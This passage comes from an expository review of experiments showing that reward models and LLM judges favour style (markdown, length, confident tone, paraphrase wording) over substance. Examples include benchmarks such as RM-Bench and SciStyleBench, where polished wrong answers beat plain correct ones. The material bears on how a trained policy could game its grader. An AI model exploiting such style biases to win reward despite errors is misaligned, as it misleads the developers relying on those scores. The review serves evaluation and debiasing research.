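Developers often care more about whether the better answer still scores higher than about the exact scores. Wu and colleagues tested this by altering pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. They usually made the same kind of change to both answers. For instance, quotation marks around an answer might justify a slightly lower score, but if both answers have them, the order should stay the same.

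Their 28 changes fall into three groups:

- Template changes put quotation marks around the text, add spaces around punctuation or append a meaningless string.
- Naturalistic changes include paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, repeated translation into Spanish and back, typos and a missing word.
- Changes for particular subjects include renaming the variables in a program, attaching misleading comments to its lines and swapping the formats of two mathematical answers.

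Some of these changes affect content as well as style. A missing word can alter a claim, and a comment that calls good code bad is a false statement that should not mislead a grader.

Ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, from 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters, were all brittle. Their accuracy fell substantially even under the naturalistic changes, and under some of the more adversarial ones it dropped below 50%, worse than guessing. Seven of the ten models give each answer a numerical score, and the most accurate of those seven on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. Even when the answers stayed in the same order, their scores often changed a lot, which could make reinforcement learning unstable.

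The mathematical pairs show one way this brittleness can arise. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could get all of these pairs right by picking the solution with the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. The original figure had overstated the model's ability to judge mathematics, though 73% is still well above chance, so the model was not relying on the box alone.

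### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For a request x, an answer y with a score s in the training data, and a paraphrase ỹ, the training minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term ties the reward to the recorded score, so the model cannot succeed by giving every answer the same number. The second term penalises any gap between the rewards for an answer and its paraphrase, and α, set to 10, controls the weight of this penalty. A comparison model was trained on the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples with the same recorded scores. The table gives percent accuracy on the original pairs before the arrow and on the changed pairs after it.

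| Type of pair | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Equal-score training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise how far accuracy drops from the original pairs to the changed ones. Equal-score training roughly halved this drop on harder chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that reduction came from the new model being 4.2 points less accurate on the original pairs, and it was only 3.6 points more accurate on the changed ones. On safety the drop also shrank, but the new model was less accurate on both sets.

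Accuracy on the changed pairs is a better guide, and it rose by 3 to 4 points in three of the four categories. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting had inflated the original accuracies. The boxed answers support this claim for mathematics, but nothing comparable explains the loss on safety. Wu and colleagues suggest the cause was a lack of safety examples in the training data, but the data also had no explicit mathematics or code, and reasoning still improved.

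Unexpectedly, the average drop under changes other than paraphrasing shrank in all four categories, although the training had included none of those changes. The drop caused by paraphrasing hardly changed on harder chat (6.6 points before training, 6.4 after) and grew slightly on reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

Wu and colleagues went further than most rewriting studies by using reward models to choose outputs. A language model wrote 64 answers to each request, and each reward model picked one. Llama 3 70B then compared the new reward model's picks with the standard model's. The new model's picks won up to 59% of the time, and its advantage persisted when the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers. A stricter control for length did not qualitatively change the results.

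This is better evidence than a smaller drop on a fixed test, but its weak point is the evaluator, Llama 3 70B. The same model had written the training paraphrases, so the new reward model may have learned some of its preferences, and Wu and colleagues did not check the outputs with people or answer keys. Selecting from 64 candidates also optimizes against the reward model much less than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

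### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a reward model computes its score also affects what a paraphrase does to it. A language model converts a request and an answer into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that encodes the text. An explicit reward model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. An implicit reward model has no such extra layer and uses the probabilities that the language model already assigns to text:

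reward = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model writes answer y to request x, π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally the one training started from, and β is a constant. An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more probable. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, uses this formula.

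Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same data. Each request was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four wordings of agreement, and the rejected answers were four wordings of disagreement. Both types of reward model ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

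A score of 2% is far worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the implicit models had learned to rank the new wordings backwards rather than simply failing to recognise them. The probabilities of the possible next words must add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from others, including words with the same meaning. If training raises "Yes" and lowers "No", "Sure" may lose probability to "Yes" while "Nope" gains some from "No". "Sure" then scores lower than "Nope". Razin and colleagues derive this effect from the equations for a training step. They also prove, for one-word answers and fixed hidden representations, that an implicit model cannot do better than 50% on words absent from its training data.

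Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route. Having to learn to write answers therefore does not seem to explain why implicit models do worse.

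The contrast was milder with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models on general chat preferences, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Both types lost accuracy, but the explicit models were usually more accurate. On mathematics and code, which the chat training had not targeted, the implicit models did as well or better, so a paraphrase test alone is not enough for choosing between the two.

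### Layout changes and identical repeats

The same tests work on general-purpose models that grade from a prompt. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that generates such tests for any judge and benchmark. The tool can change an answer's blank lines, spacing or indentation, and can also paraphrase, lengthen or shorten it. It also sends the judge identical copies, and includes tests in which the correct verdict changes.

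Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the score matched the expected one, averaged across the four judges. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. In the other two benchmarks, the judges mainly give yes-or-no verdicts about harmful or dangerous answers.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
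| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three layout changes | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording, but the results for identical copies make that hard to accept. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time even when nothing had changed, so a similar figure after a layout change is little evidence of layout's effect. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disturbed the judges more than layout changes did. The results for layout changes were close to those for identical copies, while those for paraphrases were about 26 points lower. Only the HarmBench results fit the conclusion reasonably well.

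Each of these tests used only about ten items, so one item moves a judge's result by about ten points. The figures are too rough to rank judges or types of change. The identical copies are still worth adopting, because without them researchers can mistake ordinary noise for a response to style.

### The same answer in markdown and in prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, isolated formatting more cleanly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two forms with the same content, one in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain prose. Five judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always won. Soumik measured length bias the same way, using answers that Gemini had expanded to nearly three times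 their length on average without adding facts.

| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, mathematics | Markdown, creative writing | Expanded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

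Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, so the preference for markdown was usually many times larger. But Soumik's position test used two identical answers, and a judge that notices this can easily call a tie. Norman and colleagues found position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash when the answers differed, so Soumik's test may understate position bias in ordinary use.

The length results also differ from those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. One of those judges, Llama 3.3 70B, had the strongest preference for expanded answers in Soumik's test. This is probably because ordinary pairs also differ in quality, which gives the judge another basis for its verdict, while Soumik's pairs differed almost only in length. A near-zero correlation on ordinary answers can therefore hide a bias that appears when two answers are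 equally good, as they often are late in training.

A preference for markdown might be reasonable if it makes an answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two forms for 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o's rate of 53% was close to the human rate. With only 60 human choices, the true human rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 69%, so a judge at 97% clearly differs from the people, but a judge at 73% may not. The judges' preference was generally strongest on technical and factual questions, where lists and headings are most useful, and Soumik acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real advantage there.

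These scores measure how consistently a judge prefers markdown, but not how strongly. A judge that rated markdown only a hundredth of a point higher could still choose it every time when the content is identical. Conflict tests check whether the same judge would choose an answer with a factual error because it uses a list.

### How much the prompt-based remedies helped

Soumik also tried several ways to reduce the biases without retraining the judge. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict helped most with markdown, lowering the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the bias remained. Showing the answers in both orders, and calling a tie if the verdicts disagreed, changed the markdown bias by no more than 0.06. This is unsurprising, because a judge biased toward markdown will choose it in either order.

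A combined method used step-by-step analysis, a five-part rubric and judging with the answers in both orders. It lowered the markdown bias slightly in Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.74, and in Llama, to 0.35, but raised it in Claude to 0.73. It also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain in the study. Claude had probably become a better judge overall, but a developer who looked only at agreement would have missed that its preference for markdown had not weakened.

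Step-by-step analysis also shifted the length bias toward longer answers. The bias rose from −0.04 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to 0.06 for Claude, and it did not fall for any of the five judges. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough. A remedy for one style feature therefore needs testing on others.

### Putting every answer into one style

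Soumik recommends either telling judges to disregard formatting or removing formatting differences before they grade. Style standardisation removes these differences by rewriting every answer in one common style. The judge never receives the original formatting, so there is no need to estimate how much lists or headings raise its scores.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used this to find out how much of self-preference is a preference for style. They first separated self-preference from quality, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Their measure is

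self-preference = win rate of the judge's own answers according to the judge − win rate of the same answers according to other models.

Three other models supplied the outside verdict, which matched human choices on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. For the style experiment, one of the three, DeepSeek-V3, left the panel and rewrote both sides' answers into the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". Chen and colleagues report these changes, in percentage points:

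| Judge | Common style | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The reductions range from about 30% to 60%. Style therefore seems to explain a good part, but not all, of these judges' self-preference. Chen and colleagues think the content of the answers may explain some of the rest. For example, a judge may make the same mistake when grading that it made when answering, and so fail to notice it.

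The self-preference measure could fall in this experiment even if the judge's preferences had not changed. If DeepSeek-V3 made the two answers more alike in substance as well as style, the judge and the outside models would both move toward an even split, and the gap between them would shrink. Chen and colleagues checked the content by plotting numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting, and found that they largely overlapped. This check would detect a change of subject but might miss a corrected error.

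Priest's complaints study tested standardisation more thoroughly, although the models were awarding remedies, not grades. Before the intervention, complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies than others with the same facts. In Priest's main sample, no style gap in the rate of payment exceeded half a percentage point, and the effect of relevant facts was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest style gap across the three systems. No such comparison is available for Soumik's markdown scores.

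In a preregistered test on 500 of the complaints, each in 36 styles, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every version into plain, neutral, polite and chronological prose before a model decided the remedy. When GPT-4o-mini made the decisions, its education gap fell by 94% and its status gap by 87%, measured on a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (a payment). For payments alone, the status gap fell by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. A repeat with fresh decisions on 100 of the complaints was too imprecise to confirm either reduction.

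The complaints remained informative after standardisation. Priest had edited 200 complaints in two ways, adding a documented bank error in one version and making the problem the customer's own fault in the other. After standardisation, the difference between decisions on the two versions was 99% of its original size for GPT-4o-mini and 102% for Jev. When Priest instead averaged the decisions over three standard styles, it was 96% for both. A grader needs to respond less to style and nearly as much to substance, but most rewriting studies test only the response to style.

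The same rewritten complaints, however, turned Jev's small preferences for older and college-educated styles into similarly small preferences for younger and less educated ones, and the reversal appeared again in the repeat. The standardised texts still differed in vocabulary between supposed writers, so the rewriting had not removed every cue. It is unclear from Priest's data why Jev's preferences reversed. In grading, too, a rewriter tested with one judge may not work with another.

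Individual decisions also varied about as much between versions of the same complaint after standardisation as before, probably because each standardised text is one more paraphrase and the models are sensitive to wording in general. Averaging over three styles made the scores 18% to 19% less variable, but part of that reduction comes from averaging three decisions instead of making one. For payments, the chance that two versions of a complaint received different decisions only fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. Standardisation could likewise remove a judge's average preference for a style and still leave the choice between two particular answers partly to chance.

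Rewriting answers before grading also creates a problem that mostly doesn't arise with complaints, because the rewriter may correct mistakes in the answer. In Reber and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o corrected typos even though its instructions were to change nothing else. If a rewriter also corrected an arithmetic error, a wrong answer would get the score of a right one. If it removed a hedge, the judge would grade a claim that the policy had not made. A sensible check is to standardise answers with known errors and count how many of those errors remain.

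Neither Chen and colleagues nor Priest trained a policy on verdicts about standardised answers. In such training, headings and lists would not directly increase the reward, since the judge would never see them. But training would still favour whatever the rewriter left in, such as the word choices that survived in Priest's complaints, or the impression of thoroughness created by making many points.

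## Contests between plain good answers and polished bad ones

A rewriting test measures how far style moves a score, but not whether style moves it further than a mistake does. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give one example in *RM-Bench* in which it did. They asked a reward model to score answers about Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A correct one-sentence answer scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong, but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

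The extra clause raised the score by 0.19, and the error lowered it by 0.01. A rewriting test would detect the 0.19 increase but not show whether it was large. If the error had lowered the score by a full point, the same length bias would rarely have changed a verdict. A conflict test shows which effect is larger.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, once in a confident tone and once in a cautious one, while keeping the science the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed each version separately. It gave the higher score to the confident version seven times as often as to the cautious one. But more than half of the papers tied, and the average scores were 4.6 and 4.2 out of 10, a gap slightly smaller than the standard deviation between repeated reviews of the same paper (0.49).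 The gap still mattered near the acceptance threshold, with 21% of papers passing only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. Because both versions came from the same paper, the experiment can't show whether a confident weak paper would beat a cautious strong one.

Some of that gap may also be deserved. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and hedging that often weakens a paper's claims. Conflict tests avoid this problem because stating a wrong claim more confidently can only make the answer worse.

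Researchers can build a conflict test by degrading the prose of a correct answer or by polishing a flawed one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses the second method, with a model that rewrites wrong answers in the voice of a confident expert or lays out faulty mathematics like a textbook. Degrading an answer can destroy its content, since enough misspellings make a sentence meaningless. Polishing can accidentally repair the flaw, or add correct information that partly makes up for it. The two methods also suit different purposes. Degraded answers resemble a hurried student's work, while polished mistakes are closer to what a policy is likely to produce in training, because current models seldom misspell words but still get things wrong.

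### Deliberately flawed answers in 2023

In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023), an early study of this kind, people and language models compared deliberately flawed answers. They rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. Part of that preference could be reasonable, since a short answer may leave out something useful, but preferring a false answer to an ungrammatical one is hard to justify.

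Wu and Aji ranked the answers with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, counting each comparison as a game. With their settings, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, and beating a lower-rated one adds fewer. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, so they repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

A single overall rating lets good grammar make up for a false claim. Wu and Aji therefore proposed rating each dimension of quality separately, so that evaluators judge accuracy apart from language. This improved the model judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers, possibly because a separate question about accuracy only helps graders who can check the facts.

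A later result from Liu and colleagues fits that explanation. They examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones on safety requests, but in mathematics and code the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. A separate correctness score helps little if the grader can't detect mistakes. A developer also has to decide how to combine the separate scores before using them as a training reward.

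### What bad prose costs now

The judges in Wu and Aji's study were 2023 models, and some newer graders seem much less affected by bad prose. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that scores students' personal and professional skills. Students answer questions such as how two friends leading a group project could have planned it better together. Models from the GPT-5 series look for relevant behaviour in each response, and a regression turns what they find into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 responses in various ways and rescored them.

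| Version of the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 |
| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 |
| Rewritten in very simple English | 2.89 |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

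Altering 30% of the characters left a text barely legible but lowered its score by only 0.13 points. Answering the wrong question in clean prose lowered the score by 0.73 or 1.42 points. Garbled but relevant responses scored slightly below clean responses to another question on the same skill only when 40% of the characters were altered. At that level, much of the meaning is lost, so the low score isn't good evidence of a bias against bad spelling. The versions in simple English were about 12 words shorter on average, so some of their small drop in score may reflect missing content.

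These results are encouraging, but they come from a system that was designed to ignore writing quality and uses a regression fitted to human ratings. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. A general-purpose judge with a generic prompt may behave differently. An off-topic response is also much easier to catch than one false claim in a relevant answer.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found something similar with ordinary models as reviewers. They rewrote each paper in two versions, one with features typical of native academic English and one with features typical of non-native academic English, without adding grammatical mistakes. None of the six reviewers showed a significant preference for either version. To check that the versions differed enough to detect, they told three reviewers to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as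 often as it scored the non-native version higher, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the ratio was 4.3. The reviewers could therefore detect the difference but normally gave it little weight.

### Padding the wrong answer

Extra length can still mislead some judges. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 2,092 questions from sources such as medical and law exams. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation and wrote a flawed counterpart with a fabricated fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. The judges received each pair in a plain version, a formally rewritten version, and a version with irrelevant text that roughly doubled the flawed answer's length.

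Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so Li and colleagues focused on 245 items that at least one judge got wrong. In the table, a judge gets credit only if it chooses the correct answer in both versions.

| Judge | Plain and formal versions | Plain and padded versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9% | 32.2% |
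| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Llama scored 73.9% in the first column, so it must have judged at least that share of the plain pairs correctly. If both columns cover the same questions, Llama stopped choosing the right answer on at least 42% of them when the wrong one got longer. The preference for longer answers that Llama showed in Soumik's experiment can therefore make it choose a wrong answer.

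GPT-4o-mini's low scores are harder to attribute to style. It chose the correct answer for only 12.5% of the items with fabricated facts, so it may often have failed on the plain version too. The choice of items also makes every judge's score lower than it would be on the full set.

Li and colleagues made another 139 hard items without using the judges' errors to select them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 76.3%, but scored only 36.7% when the flaw was a missing qualification. No judge was clearly better than chance on those items, though there were only 30 of them. Leaving out a qualification tends to make an answer sound more certain, which may have helped the flawed answers win.

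The seven judges also graded the restyled pairs that Lai and colleagues built from JudgeBench. On reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 92.0% to 78.0%. The other five lost at least 16 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 74.5% to 39.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.4% to 23.6%. The two judges that were most accurate at the start lost the least, which fits the idea that style matters most when a judge can't work out the answer itself. The size of the drops partly reflects how Lai and colleagues selected their biases.

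### The nine comparisons in RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests the conflict in both directions. It contains 1,327 requests about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code, each with a better and a worse answer. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used answer keys or software tests to pick a correct and an incorrect one. For general-knowledge chat, they inserted factual errors and had people confirm them.

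Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons, and a three-by-three matrix shows the reward model's accuracy on each.

Consider an imaginary reward model for which being correct is worth 0.6 points and each step up in style is also worth 0.6, while the difference between two scores has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its accuracy would be:

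| Better answer's style | Worse answer concise | Worse answer detailed | Worse answer in markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Detailed | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Markdown | 96% | 88% | 73% |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style, and is 73% for this imaginary model. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the better answer is also more elaborate, and is 91%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the worse answer is more elaborate. It is 42%, so the model does worse than guessing on these pairs, even though it usually picks the better answer when the styles match.

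The best reward model of 2024 had a similar profile. The table compares it with the example and with two other models from Liu and colleagues' top 20.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary example | 91 | 73 | 42 | 69 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

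Skywork's model behaved roughly as if one step up in style were worth nearly as much as being correct. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on the Hard split. SOLAR had the highest Hard accuracy of the 20 but also the lowest Easy accuracy, so it seems to have mildly preferred plainer answers rather than been better at spotting mistakes. A gain on the Hard split is therefore an improvement only if Easy accuracy doesn't fall as a result. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing remedies raised Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy.

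Skywork's Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The styles differ fairly little in code, where correct answers average 503 tokens in the concise style and 664 in markdown. But Skywork could hardly tell working code from broken code, averaging only 54.5% over all nine comparisons, so even a modest difference in style decided many comparisons.

In general-knowledge chat, the difference in length is much larger, with concise correct answers averaging 40 tokens and wrong answers in markdown averaging 489. The comparison is also less fair, because the long answer may contain much useful material besides its error. Scoring the short answer as better therefore assumes that correctness outweighs completeness. The checks that Liu and colleagues describe took place before GPT-4o shortened the answers, and a summary of a wrong answer might leave out the mistake.

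These scores are for reward models that are now two years old, but developers still routinely use the benchmark to test reward models trained to resist the influence of style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes it as an effective alternative to RewardBench, where scores are close to the maximum.

### Does a better conflict score lead to a better policy?

Liu and colleagues also studied four reward models trained on different preference datasets, along with the policies trained on their scores. In chat, the higher a reward model's Hard accuracy, the less its policy's score fell when an automatic evaluation controlled for length and markdown. On mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench accuracy correlated with the policies' performance at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

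Most tests of judges lack this kind of evidence, but four reward models is a very small sample. Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They explain that code answers tend to share one style, but the choice could have made the correlation look stronger.

Explicit reward models usually did better than implicit ones in Razin and colleagues' paraphrase tests, but in RM-Bench, implicit models were 2 to 5 points more accurate on average than explicit models trained on the same data when they had a reference model for comparison. Without one, they did worse.

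### Fifteen versions of a scientific idea

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured style bias, sensitivity to substance, and performance when style and substance conflict, all on the same material. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 research ideas from conference papers. DeepSeek-V3 produced 15 versions of each idea, including a plain one and a paraphrase. Some versions change only the style, for example by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others change the substance by removing the idea's support, adding a logical flaw or adding real detail. The remaining versions combine changes, such as a hollow idea written in visionary language.

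Six judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this under three conditions: no background literature, papers from the same field, and papers retrieved for the particular idea.

The style bias index is the average of

|(S_style − S_plain) − (S_paraphrase − S_plain)|,

where S is a judge's score for that version. The plain version's score appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

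|S_style − S_paraphrase|.

The index therefore compares each style only with the paraphrase. Ji and colleagues call the plain version the neutral reference, but changing its score would not affect the index.

Because the index uses absolute values, both noise and bias raise it. If a judge had no style preference but its scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected index would be 0.56. The four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566, and Ji and colleagues' figures don't show whether this came from noise, bias or both. Clarity had by far the largest effect of the five criteria, 1.185. A wordy or grandiose rewrite may really be less clear, so some of the measured bias is probably fair criticism of the writing.

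The other two measures give the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance gets the higher score. The substance recognition rate covers pairs such as the enriched and plain versions of an idea, while the adversarial win rate covers pairs of a plain strong idea and a persuasive weak one. Both count a tie as a failure, so a judge that scores every idea the same gets 0, not 0.5.

This makes middling results hard to interpret. Suppose a judge picks the stronger idea in 50% of pairs, calls a tie in 30% and picks the weaker idea in 20%. Its rate is 0.50, which looks like guessing, although it was right in 71% of the pairs where it picked a winner. The judges' averages of 0.504 for substance and 0.554 for conflicts could result from a similar pattern.

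### A style detector and a judge that stopped discriminating

Ji and colleagues then trained a small model to detect style. The judge itself stays the same, but it also receives the detector's output, which describes the idea's style, how far that style departs from neutral writing, and what the judge should avoid rewarding. The table gives results for the four general-purpose judges, averaged over the three background settings. Each arrow runs from the result without the detector to the result with it.

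| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Wins in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

Average style bias fell only because of Llama, a weak judge that started with very high bias. Without Llama, the average rises slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46. Both larger judges became more sensitive to style. The gains in substance recognition and conflicts are much more consistent, since all four judges improved on both.

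It is less certain that those gains would carry over to unfamiliar writing. The benchmark's versions include hollow and flawed ideas as well as verbose and grand ones. If the detector's labels also include the hollow and flawed ones, they may partly reveal to the judge which ideas are weak.

A perfect conflict score can also come from overcorrection. When a strong general-purpose model supplied the style warnings instead, Qwen3.5-4B picked the better idea in every conflict, but its substance recognition fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its style bias doubled to 1.28. A judge that marks down persuasive writing would get similar scores, since in every conflict in the test the weaker idea is the one written persuasively.

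OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to review papers, failed in the opposite way. When it received background papers from the idea's field, its style bias index was only 0.078, the lowest of any judge without help, so a test of style invariance alone would have ranked it first. But its substance recognition and conflict rates were both zero, meaning it never scored the better idea higher. Since its scores also hardly changed between styles, it probably gave nearly every idea the same score, a failure called score collapse. The detector raised the two rates only to 0.02 and 0.03 in this setting, though it helped much more when the background papers matched the idea.

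Simply asking a judge to consider style had mixed effects. In the ablation, which compared remedies on one judge, Qwen3.5-4B, the instruction made all three measures worse, and the conflict rate fell from 0.90 to 0.77. The larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.57 to 0.77 on conflicts, but its style bias also rose. A developer would have to test such an instruction on the judge they plan to use.

### How well the rewrites kept the substance

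The style bias index also depends on the rewrites leaving the ideas intact. Two people checked a sample, but Ji and colleagues report its size inconsistently. Their text gives 320 pairs, with the substance preserved in 93.1%, while their table gives 240 pairs and 92.5%. The figures probably differ because the table leaves out two of the style-only versions, one emphasising novelty and the other practical applications. It lists six kinds of rewrite with 40 pairs each, so adding 40 for each missing version would make 320. The percentages are compatible with this explanation.

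In several rows, the table gives 98.3% as the share of pairs that differed only in style. This figure is harder to explain, because no whole number of pairs out of 40, or of ratings out of 80, produces it.

The two samples lead to much the same conclusion, so the discrepancy between them matters less than the differences between styles. Substance survived in 97.5% of the paraphrases but only 87.5% of the most heavily promoted versions, which combined vision, novelty and practical promise. The checkers thought that 17.5% of those versions had changed in quality, so the judges may have been responding partly to substance. The published check also covers only rewrites that were supposed to preserve substance. The conflict results depend on the hollow and flawed versions being worse, and this is mainly an assumption that DeepSeek-V3 followed its instructions.

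### Planted flaws and styles chosen in advance

Most of these tests use flaws that a model inserted on request, and the choice of that model can greatly affect judges' accuracy. When Li and colleagues used Claude instead of GPT-4o to write the flawed answers, accuracy fell by as much as 40 points, even though the flaws had the same subtlety ratings. The judges' ranking stayed similar on most measures, so conflict tests are more useful for comparing judges than for predicting how often one will fail. RM-Bench partly avoids the problem in mathematics and code, where the wrong answers contain GPT-4o's own mistakes, but a current policy will make different mistakes.

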